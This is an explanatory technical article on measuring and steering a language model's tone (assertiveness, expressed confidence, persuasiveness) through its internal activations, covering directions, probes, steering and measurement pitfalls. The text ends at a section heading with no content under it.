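# Monitoring and steering a language model's tone through its internal representations

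## How a language model's activations can be read and changed

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. For each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far, such as its language, subject and tone. Researchers have tried to measure how assertive, confident or persuasive a text is from the activations, and to change the activations so that the model writes in a different tone.

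Tone matters in practice because a model can sound certain when it is wrong. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, point out that language models routinely state false claims in decisive language. They tested whether hedging phrases such as "I think" at least track the model's own certainty, which they estimated by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the first. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the same phrase went with different levels of certainty on different tasks, and different phrases within one task went with similar levels. People also hear a statement without a hedge as a confident assertion, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

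Errors are still common enough for this to matter. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score penalises wrong answers but not refusals, so the 12-point gap means the model gets roughly one question in eight wrong. The benchmark does not measure the tone of those answers. People cannot be relied on to notice such errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. With feedback after each question, they learned to trust a reliable assistant (67% of the time) over an unreliable one (21%). Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of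 the time and one that had always been right 38%, which Jones and colleagues count as equally persuasive.

A warning that a passage sounds confident could be useful, as could a way to make it sound less so, but the warning would not mean that the passage is false. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces models' inflated statements of confidence to a small set of internal components, which respond to the answer given largely regardless of whether it is right.

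### From text to activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how the model processes them. A tokenizer splits the text and gives each token a number from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table learned in training turns that number into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which brings in information from other tokens in the text. The model converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

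Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

x(next layer) = x + update(x)

The running sum is called the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering work, each activation has 1,600 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in 1,600-dimensional space. A model with 16 layers produces 3,200 activations for a 200-token answer.

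Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, a researcher can easily intervene by adding a vector of their own. Later layers receive that vector in the same form as an update from an earlier layer, and it stays in the sum unless something later cancels it.

Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) studied assertiveness, one aspect of tone, in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*. Using 645 texts that people had rated for assertiveness, they fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model to predict the ratings and recorded its residual stream at all 16 layers. The activations of assertive and unassertive texts differed most around layers 5 and 6. Only 25 of the texts counted as assertive under their cutoff, and training on the ratings may have increased the difference, so the result is weak evidence about larger models in ordinary use. It still illustrates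 the kind of object under study, which is a difference between groups of activations at a particular layer.

### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A direction is a vector of length 1, written v. It picks out one line through activation space, in the way that "north-east" picks out a line on a map. The projection of an activation h onto v measures how far h lies along that line. One computes it as a dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

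h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … 

Any activation h then splits into a part along the direction, (h · v)v, and a remainder at right angles to it. Dividing the projection h · v by the length of h gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between h and v. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare two directions.

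This arithmetic does not guarantee that a direction means anything. The assumption that some directions do is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its popular form, it holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version is false because some features have a different structure. For instance, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single line can capture. Many cases support the weak version, including sentiment, refusal and persuasion, but it is almost impossible to refute because it allows any given feature to lack a direction.

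They propose making the claim about one feature at a time and naming the model, layer and data. The choice of feature can greatly affect the result. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, researchers using linear probes (weighted sums fitted on labelled examples) could distinguish black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When they relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%. If researchers fail to find a direction for "confidence", the reason might likewise be that the label doesn't match what the model represents.

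Assertiveness comes in degrees, so when applied to tone, the hypothesis must account for more than two separable groups. Positions further along the direction should correspond to more assertive text. Braun lists this as a separate requirement and adds that it may hold only over a limited range, beyond which moving further changes little.

### Reading and writing

Monitoring assertiveness takes little compute once its direction v is known. The monitor takes a token's activation h at some layer, computes h · v, and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold. Someone has to choose the layer, the threshold and the tokens to score. By default, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) uses the last token to measure a concept in a given text, and every token of the response to follow something the model is doing as it writes, such as lying.

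Writing to the activations, usually called steering, means adding a multiple of the direction while the model generates:

h becomes h + αv

The steering strength α sets the size of the push, and a negative value pushes the other way. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, write the formula with a separate α for every layer and token position, though the common practice is to fix one value for all of them. Ablation removes the component along the direction altogether:

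h becomes h − (h · v)v

In a two-dimensional example, the vector v = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and the activation is h = (2, 1). The projection of h onto v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

| Operation | Activation | Projection on v | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Steering, α = 1.5 | (2.9, 2.2) | 3.5 | 0.96 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |

Steering raised the projection by exactly α, as it does for any h when v has length 1. With a threshold of 3, the monitor would now flag a text that it passed before. Steering raises the projection even if the model writes the same words, so evidence that it changes the tone has to come from the text.

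Neither operation changes the part of h at right angles to v, which is (0.8, −0.6). This makes intervening along one direction attractive, but it leaves other properties unchanged only if their directions are also at right angles to v. Suppose that u = (1, 0) tracks formality. Its cosine similarity with v is 0.6, so steering assertiveness by 1.5 also raises formality by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, from 2 to 2.9. Braun calls such directions entangled.

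Unlike steering with a negative α, ablation changes an activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself. It subtracts 2.0 from the projection in this example, but it would add 0.2 for an activation of (1, −1), whose projection is −0.2. Ablation therefore removes variation along the direction, and it makes text less assertive only if a projection of zero corresponds to a mild tone. Because zero is just the origin of the coordinate system, some experiments set the projection to an average value instead.

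Values of α from different studies are hard to compare because many researchers do not scale their steering vectors to length 1. The size of the change at α = 1 is then the vector's own length. The ablation formula above assumes length 1. For a vector of any other length, one divides the projected component by the squared length.

A direction that detects a feature well may not work well for changing it. Zou and colleagues warned of this in 2023, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about image models, where a classifier may separate two classes even though no consistent direction turns one into the other. Lee and colleagues distinguish the stage where information about a feature forms in the activations from the stage where later layers use it to produce the output. A probe may find information that the later layers don't use.

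Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. Suppose someone halves the unit of the second coordinate, so that its values double and the activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 2). The steering vector must then become (0.6, 1.6) to produce the same shift as before, and the probe's weights must become (0.6, 0.4) to give the same reading of 2.0. Both were (0.6, 0.8) before the change, and they now point about 36 degrees apart. Cosine similarities also change with the units, so using one vector for both jobs, or calling two directions "similar", relies on an assumption about the right way to measure angles.

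Why steering works is also unsettled, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They propose that steering shifts the odds a language model assigns to a concept before it takes the prompt into account. In their formula, each unit of steering strength, α, adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of those odds, and examples in the prompt add to the same total. Equal increases in α can therefore change a behaviour's probability by very different amounts. If its log-odds go from −4 to −1 to 2, its probability goes from about 2% to 27% to 88%. The formula predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour closely (a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data), mainly on yes-or-no questions about adopted personas. The tone of free text may not follow the same curve, but if it does, a small increase in α could turn a mild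 answer into a strident one.

### Where the methods came from

Steering in its present form dates from 2023, but it builds on earlier work with word vectors (king minus man plus woman lands near queen) and on image models that could add a smile to a face. In August, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by optimisation, but activation addition needed only two prompts and a subtraction. In October, Zou and colleagues used the name representation engineering for a wider programme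 that combined reading a model's representations with controlling them, with honesty as its main example. In December, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced noise in the steering vector by averaging the differences over many pairs of prompts, often hundreds, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. Much later work on tone uses this method or a close variant.

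### What has to be true for tone

Applying these methods to tone depends on a chain of four claims:

1. Some direction tracks tone, so that projections onto it rise and fall with readers' ratings of existing texts.
2. The direction also predicts the tone of text that the model itself generates, which is what a monitor has to judge.
3. Changing the activations along the direction changes the tone that readers find in the output.
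4. Little else changes with it, including the accuracy of the answers and the quality of the prose.

A monitor needs only the first two, so it could work well even if steering along the same direction had no effect. A vector found by trial and error might provide control, which requires the last two, even if it is a poor detector.

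## What assertiveness, confidence and persuasiveness mean and how they are measured

Testing any of these four claims requires a way to measure tone, and researchers use overlapping names for quantities that can come apart. "Confidence" causes the most trouble. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, use the word for a signal inside the model that predicts whether an answer is correct. The "internal certainty" that Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, report is a number that the model gives when they ask how sure it is, rescaled to fit how often it is right. It helps to keep five quantities apart:

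| Term | Definition | What a researcher needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | How forcefully a text puts its claims forward, as readers rate it | The text and some readers |
| Expressed confidence | How sure a speaker sounds from the wording of an answer | The question, the answer and a listener |
| Stated confidence | A number or category that the model gives when asked how sure it is | A further question to the model |
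| Correctness estimate | An internal signal that predicts whether the answer is right, whatever its wording | The activations, and answers already marked right or wrong |
| Persuasiveness | How far a text changes what its readers believe or do | The readers' beliefs or behaviour, before and after |

A model might write that the 29th largest city in England is "without any doubt Bournemouth". This answer is assertive and expresses high confidence. The same model might reply "60%" if asked for its confidence as a percentage. A probe on its activations might indicate that the answer is probably wrong, and the answer might not persuade a reader.

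Assertiveness and expressed confidence are the most similar of the three, but expressed confidence requires a claim that could be true or false. For example, "Stop interrupting me" is assertive, but it has no probability of being true because it is a command.

Cho and colleagues trained probes to estimate correctness using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Across 11 models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on a single dataset did at best slightly better than guessing on others (0.39 to 0.66), so a correctness estimate can't be assumed to work on questions unlike its training examples.

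### Expressed confidence as a listener's doubt

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define verbal uncertainty, the opposite of expressed confidence, as the doubt that an utterance leaves in a listener:

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Here P is a proposition, U is the utterance, C is the context, and Pr(P | U, C) is the probability a listener assigns to P after hearing U in C. In their example, C is the question "What is the 29th largest city in England?" and P is the proposition that it is Bournemouth. Suppose a listener thinks P is 40% likely after hearing "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" and 90% likely after hearing "Bournemouth". Whether or not Bournemouth is correct, the first answer has a verbal uncertainty of 0.6 and the second 0.1, so their expressed confidence is 0.4 and 0.9.

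The result depends on the listener. A geographer who knows the ranking would give P the same probability after either answer, so the formula would show no difference in tone. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) avoids this by specifying a listener who judges only from the response.

Listeners disagree about how much certainty a phrase expresses. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The verbal uncertainty of "It is possible that it's Bournemouth" would then range from 0.11 to 0.83. People also took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it concerned deafness than when it concerned insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common. In practice, researchers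 average over many listeners or use a language model to imitate a typical one.

### Estimating the model's own uncertainty

Judging a tone overconfident requires comparing it with something else, such as whether the answer is correct or how uncertain the model is. Researchers usually estimate the model's uncertainty by asking it the same question repeatedly.

Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of this kind. One samples K answers and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so that "Bournemouth" and "It's Bournemouth" count as one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers, the entropy is

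H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If six of ten sampled answers are "Bournemouth", three are "Norwich" and one is "Derby", the three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy H, using natural logarithms, for a total of 0.90. H would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30, its maximum, if they all differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides H by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 in this example.

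Yona and colleagues, like Liu and Cohan, instead measure the share of fresh samples that do not contradict a given answer. This share would be 0.6 for "Bournemouth" and 0.1 for "Derby". The entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the user sees, because it describes the question rather than a particular answer.

Both measures capture how much the answers vary, which is only a proxy for uncertainty. A model that repeats the same wrong answer every time has zero semantic entropy, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) counts this as a failure of the measure. But such a model may actually be certain, in which case low entropy accurately measures its uncertainty and is only a poor detector of errors. Cho and colleagues' results fit this interpretation, since their correctness probes far outperformed semantic entropy on misconceptions but only tied with it on standard questions.

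There are also problems with measuring uncertainty itself. A small sample can miss meanings that the model would sometimes produce, and sorting answers into separate groups ignores how similar the groups are, as *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes. The measured uncertainty also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. In *HACK* (2025), the same models produced more wrong answers with low entropy when the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.5.

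Other methods don't give a settled value to check against either. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three estimators to the same written reasoning. The first uses activations together with token probabilities, the second uses token probabilities alone, and the third resamples each step. The model QwQ-32B answered 11% of a set of very hard expert questions correctly, and the estimators put its average confidence on that set at 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 respectively. Part of the disagreement comes from arbitrary scales, since the second estimator has no natural upper limit and the paper divides it by 8 and caps it at 1.

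### Four hard cases

A program that measures confidence by counting hedges ("maybe") and boosters ("certainly") treats a bare answer, such as "Bournemouth", as neutral because the answer contains neither. Most listeners would take the speaker to be committed to the answer, so its expressed confidence is high. Gani and colleagues likewise instructed their LLM judge, a language model that scores texts against a rubric, to give "The answer is 100" the top score. The assertiveness of a bare answer is less clear, because a reader may find it confident without finding it forceful.

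People sometimes hedge to be polite. In an example from Ulmer and colleagues, someone says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" when they are sure of it, and people hedge more when speaking to a manager, teacher or parent. A listener who knows this convention will discount "might", but the formula can account for that only if the context C includes the relationship between speaker and listener. An LLM judge that receives only the sentence is likely to interpret the hedge as uncertainty.

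Papers disagree more about how to score a firm "I don't know". Ji and colleagues' judge rates such answers as high in verbal uncertainty, because they give a listener no reason to favour any particular answer. Gani and colleagues tell their judge to give any answer that avoids the question, such as "not enough information", the maximum decisiveness score of 1.0. Yona and colleagues exclude these answers. Each choice is defensible, because the speaker expresses no confidence in any answer but complete confidence that they don't know. If a model says "I don't know" every time, its semantic entropy is also near zero, which Ji and colleagues call an artefact of using entropy as a proxy for uncertainty.

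The last case is a gentle but manipulative text: "I could be wrong, and it's entirely your decision, but perhaps your sister isn't being quite honest with you about the money." Suppose the writer has no reason to suspect the sister. The sentence is low in both assertiveness and expressed confidence, yet it may well change what the reader believes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the person's autonomy, whereas rational persuasion relies on evidence that the person can scrutinise. This distinction does not depend on forcefulness. A pharmacist who says "Never take these two together" is highly assertive without being manipulative. A monitor for assertive tone would therefore flag the pharmacist's warning and miss the remark about the sister.

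### Human ratings and LLM judges

Assertiveness is defined as what readers report, so every other measure is judged against human ratings. Those ratings are noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues had 14 coders rate 800 texts from five sources, including Reddit arguments, newspaper comments and scientific writing. Individual coders' scores correlated with the average score at about 0.7.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the ratings and checked its predictions against a survey in which 467 Americans each rated four explanations of why a political statement was true or false. Some explanations were originals, and GPT-4o had rewritten others to be more or less assertive. The predicted scores correlated with people's ratings at a little under 0.6 overall, but at only 0.05 among the versions written to be unassertive. The predictor was therefore much better at distinguishing assertive versions from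 unassertive ones than at ranking the unassertive ones. The model's rescaled stated confidence correlated with people's ratings at 0.15, so readers could infer very little about the model's confidence from the tone.

LLM judges cost far less than people. The judge that Gani and colleagues use, Gemini-2.5-Flash, correlated with human ratings at 0.88 on 300 short answers containing a hedge, and at 0.63 on 759 longer texts from Ghafouri and colleagues' dataset. Its scores therefore account for about 78% of the variation in human ratings in the first set and 40% in the second. The short answers were an easy test because the judge's instructions include scored examples of phrases such as "probably" and "about even". The number of answers per prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. A smaller judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, correlated with human ratings at 0.44 on the short answers when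 it scored them one at a time and at 0.83 when it scored twenty in one prompt.

Tone can also bias a judge that is assessing something else, such as correctness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that LLM judges assessing correctness marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. Human judges were almost unaffected, with an accuracy of 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. If a researcher steers a model to hedge more and has an LLM judge check the answers, the model's accuracy may appear to fall even though only the wording has changed.

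### Word lists

Counting hedges and boosters is easy and transparent, but *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) shows that it can be badly misleading. Chen collected 85 interviews with four public commentators, containing 32,625 sentences, and counted negative words and words of certainty for each month. The two counts rose and fell together for all four speakers, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.93, as if each became more certain when gloomy. Two established word lists gave the same pattern. When a language model instead classified every sentence by its meaning, the correlation for the investor Ray Dalio fell from 0.85 to 0.21, and none of the four speakers showed a significant positive correlation.

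The word list marked 547 of Dalio's sentences as highly certain. The language model labelled 223 of them (41%) differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. One of the 223 begins "I think for everyone and for me". The list counts "everyone" as a word of certainty and does not include "I think", so it scores a personal reflection as an emphatic claim. It also scores "never absolutely totally confident" as certain, although "never" negates the phrase, and does the same with "a certain body", where "certain" means "particular".

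Chen's reference labels come from a language model rather than people, so the 41% measures disagreement between the list and the model. Human listeners might agree with the list on some sentences, since "I think" is often a habit of speech. The model was also instructed to prefer "neutral" when unsure, which would move some sentences out of the certain group. A second language model gave similar average results on ten samples of 100 sentences, but the two models may have labelled individual sentences differently. However, the examples are hard to dispute, and a longer list would not fix these errors because the meaning depends on how the words combine.

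### Measuring persuasion

Persuasiveness is a text's effect on people, so it cannot be measured from the text alone. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies measured it as attitude change, intended behaviour, compliance, support for a policy, or how effective people thought a message was. People's ratings of effectiveness may overstate the real effect.

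The choice of method for measuring persuasiveness affects the results in ways that researchers do not yet understand. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares eight methods. Methods that score the same kind of outcome (belief, argument or behaviour) agreed no better than methods that score different kinds, with average agreement of 0.13 and 0.30 respectively. Methods that set similar tasks, either rational persuasion or manipulation, seemed to agree more than methods that set different ones (0.45 against 0.06), but with only eight methods this difference could be chance.

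LLM judges have a mixed record at measuring persuasiveness. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models' judgments of whether an argument would change a belief agreed only slightly with whether people's beliefs had changed. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotion. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), by contrast, reports that a judge's scores separated debate replies that had shifted someone's view from those that had not, with a high AUROC. Both results can be true because a high AUROC requires only that effective replies tend to score higher than ineffective ones, whereas agreement on yes-or-no labels also requires the right cutoff.

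Sounding sure is related to persuading people, but the relationship varies. Ulmer and colleagues review research that found confident speakers seem persuasive at first but lose credibility once they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge is more resilient.

### Whether models' hedges and rhetoric match their grounds

Researchers can measure both the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence, then test whether they match. Yona and colleagues score each answer as 1 minus the gap between the two, then average the scores so that every level of internal confidence has equal weight. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Under ordinary instructions, GPT and Gemini models of the time scored 0.52 to 0.57, and the best score when models were asked to hedge was 0.70. *MetaFaith* (2025) likewise found that models not told to express uncertainty sound decisive regardless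 of their internal confidence.

Liu and Cohan found that a phrase's link to a model's certainty shifts between tasks. This counts against the idea that models use hedges in their own way that readers could learn to interpret, such as writing "perhaps" when fairly sure. When Liu and Cohan used each phrase's average confidence to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing it, GPT-5's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 within a task and 0.26 across tasks. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge at all. Without those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For such models, the presence of a hedge is much more informative than the choice of hedge.

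Using two of their three estimators, Gani and colleagues found that the steps reasoning models write before answering understated the models' confidence more often than they overstated it. A direction that tracks expressed confidence in final answers may therefore behave differently on written reasoning.

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) examines whether rhetoric goes beyond the evidence, comparing 75 essays each by experts, non-experts and language models. The models' essays averaged 7.1 tricolons (three parallel phrases in a row), against 3.7 in the experts' essays. They also contained twice as much of what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, mentions of complexity that do not qualify any particular claim (0.114 per sentence against 0.057). Genuine markers, such as "may" or a reference to evidence, were only slightly less common than in the experts' essays (0.242 against 0.283).

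Bakhshi combines these into a divergence score:

(rhetorical devices per sentence × performed hesitancy) ÷ (genuine markers + 1)

The models averaged 0.017 on this score and the experts 0.009. Because of the added 1, the divisor is 1.24 for the models and 1.28 for the experts, so genuine markers hardly affect the comparison, which mostly reflects rhetoric and performed hesitancy. The score also counts wording that signals evidence without checking whether any evidence supports the claim. A language model did the annotation, with no formal check against human coders. The prompts also told the essay-writing models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which could have changed how often they used either kind of hedge. The study is better evidence that the models have a recognisable style than that they claim more than their evidence supports. It suggests that a detector which treats every hedge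 as a sign of caution will misread model-written essays.

### How label errors reach a probe

A probe for tone needs texts labelled by one of these instruments, and mistakes in the labels affect the probe differently depending on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose a researcher takes the average activation of texts labelled assertive and subtracts the average of the rest. Random mistakes put some texts in the wrong group, which moves the two averages closer together, but on average the difference still points the same way. Systematic mistakes change its direction. For example, if a word list tends to label gloomy passages as certain, part of the resulting direction will track gloom. Testing the probe on more labels from the same list will not expose the problem, because those labels contain the same mistakes.

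How a study scores "I don't know" could have the same effect. Ji and colleagues use judge scores to select the examples from which they extract a direction for verbal uncertainty. Their judge rates refusals to answer as highly uncertain, so the direction may mix declining to answer with hedging an answer. Gani and colleagues' scoring rule would count the same refusals as maximally decisive, so a probe trained on those labels could score "I don't know" as decisive rather than uncertain.

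## Extracting a direction for tone, and whether one direction is enough

Once a researcher has texts with tone labels, extracting a direction takes little computation. One runs the texts through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and token position, and averages them within each group. The difference-in-means vector is

d = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation of the assertive texts and μ₋ that of the hedged ones. Dividing d by its own length gives the direction v. The main alternative is to fit a linear probe and use its weights as the vector.

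In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied a careful version of this method to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. For most analyses they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

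There is no agreed rule for choosing the layer. Tsujimura and Tagade chose the layer where assertive and unassertive texts differed most. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, scored each layer on two emotion datasets and used the lower score, which penalises a layer that works on only one kind of text. The prompt also matters, because a layer that looks uninformative under one prompt may be informative under another. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify six emotions in tweets from the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. At the final layer, accuracy was 54% when the prompt contained only the tweet, 79% when it also asked the model to identify the emotion, and 56% with a longer version of the same request.

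### Keeping length, topic and source out of the vector

A difference in means contains every average difference between the two groups, whether or not it concerns tone. Suppose that one coordinate of an activation tracks tone and another tracks the length of the text. If the assertive texts are short and average (2, −3), while the hedged texts are long and average (0, 1), then d = (2, −4), and its larger component tracks text length. Scaled to unit norm, d is (0.45, −0.89), so a long assertive text at (2, 1) scores 0 and a short hedged text at (0, −3) scores 2.7. A monitor using this direction would rate the hedged text as more assertive, and steering along it would mostly push the model towards shorter text.

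If the researcher instead picks assertive and hedged texts of equal length, the averages might be (2, −1) and (0, −1). The difference is then (2, 0), which reflects only tone.

Topic can mislead in the same way, for instance if the assertive texts are about politics and the hedged ones about medicine. A common remedy is to collect two answers to each question, one assertive and one hedged, that make the same claim. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting one answer's representation from the other's cancels whatever the two share. The average of these differences equals the difference between the group averages, so the benefit comes from balancing the data, not from a different calculation. Pairing does not remove properties that differ within every pair. For example, hedges add words, so the hedged answer will tend to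 be longer unless someone deliberately evens out the lengths.

Another option is to add texts that reverse the correlation between tone and the unwanted property, such as long assertive texts and short hedged ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested a version of this for true and false statements. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites (such as "larger than" and "smaller than") worked better on other datasets than probes trained on one kind alone.

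When the texts come from several sources, a researcher can compute a difference-in-means vector for each source and remove that component from the activations, as Tsujimura and Tagade did. This may also remove some of the tone, because sources differ in how assertive they are. Suppose the source direction is (0.6, 0.8) in the example above. Removing it from the clean difference (2, 0) leaves (1.28, −0.96), which has a smaller tone component and a new length component. A researcher can avoid this by computing the tone difference within each source and averaging the results, provided every source has enough texts of both kinds.

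Sofroniew and colleagues found that things other than emotion could affect their vectors. To reduce this, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the main axes that account for half of the variation, and removed those axes from the emotion vectors. Their qualitative findings were the same without this step. When Khan and colleagues applied the same step to two small Qwen models, the vectors separated emotions better but did not consistently improve at predicting whether a text was positive or negative.

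Even with good controls, finding a direction doesn't show that the model uses it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) extracted a direction for capitulation, in which a model gives up its answer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction passed a significance test that controlled for the question, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour.

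### Fitting a probe

A probe predicts the label as a weighted sum, w · h + b. Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

sum over texts of (w · h + b − y)² + λ|w|²

where y is the label and λ sets a penalty on large weights. Logistic regression converts the same weighted sum into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)), and usually adds a similar penalty. Ridge regression can use readers' ratings as they stand, whereas a difference in means needs a cutoff between assertive and unassertive.

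With two groups and no penalty, the least-squares weights are proportional to C⁻¹d, where C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how far they vary together. For the length-matched texts, d = (2, 0). If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each group, so that longer texts also lie further along the tone axis, the probe's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting length cancels variation in the tone coordinate that is unrelated to tone, and the gap between the groups grows from 2 standard deviations to 3.3. This makes the probe the better detector, but steering with it would also lower the length coordinate, which steering with the difference in means would not change. The two methods are sure to give the same direction only if activations vary equally in every direction.

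Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call the difference in means a pattern and the probe a filter, terms borrowed from neuroimaging. The filter is the direction that best detects a concept, and the pattern is the direction activations move when the concept changes. To test the distinction, they trained an image classifier on bird photographs whose backgrounds always matched the species, and penalised it for relying on the background along various directions. On the hardest group of photographs, accuracy was about 61–63% with the direction from a probe fitted without a penalty and above 94% with the difference in means. The experiment involved training an image model, so it supports using the difference in means to steer text only by analogy.

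The evidence from language models is mixed. Marks and Tegmark extracted truth directions from statements about cities and used them to shift a model's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction closed 77% of the gap between the model's outputs on false and true statements, while the logistic regression direction closed only 13%, although the two classified statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they closed 58% and 55% of the gap, respectively.

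Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, offer an explanation for why a probe can predict well and steer badly. If one describes activations by their principal axes, along which they vary independently, ridge regression gives each axis the weight

(covariance with the label) ÷ (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of texts. Consider an axis with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1. Without a penalty, its weight is 0.25. Another axis hardly varies at all, with a variance of 0.0001, and has a covariance of 0.001 by chance. Its weight is 10, so it dominates the probe. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001. As λ grows further, the weights approach the direction of the covariance itself, which for two equal groups is the difference in means.

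One experiment tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. The unpenalised probe fitted the data best. But replacing one person's component along the probe's direction with another's brought the model's predicted decade no closer to the second person's than doing nothing (a mean squared error of 13.7 in both cases). A strongly penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1. The problem is likely to be worse for tone because rated texts are scarce. An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so an unpenalised regression on 645 texts could fit even random labels perfectly.

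Neither a penalty nor a held-out test set drawn from the same data guarantees a good probe. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker felt, even when the speaker hid it. It was right on 39–83% of held-out dialogues, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content.

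### The tone a model reads and the tone it is about to write

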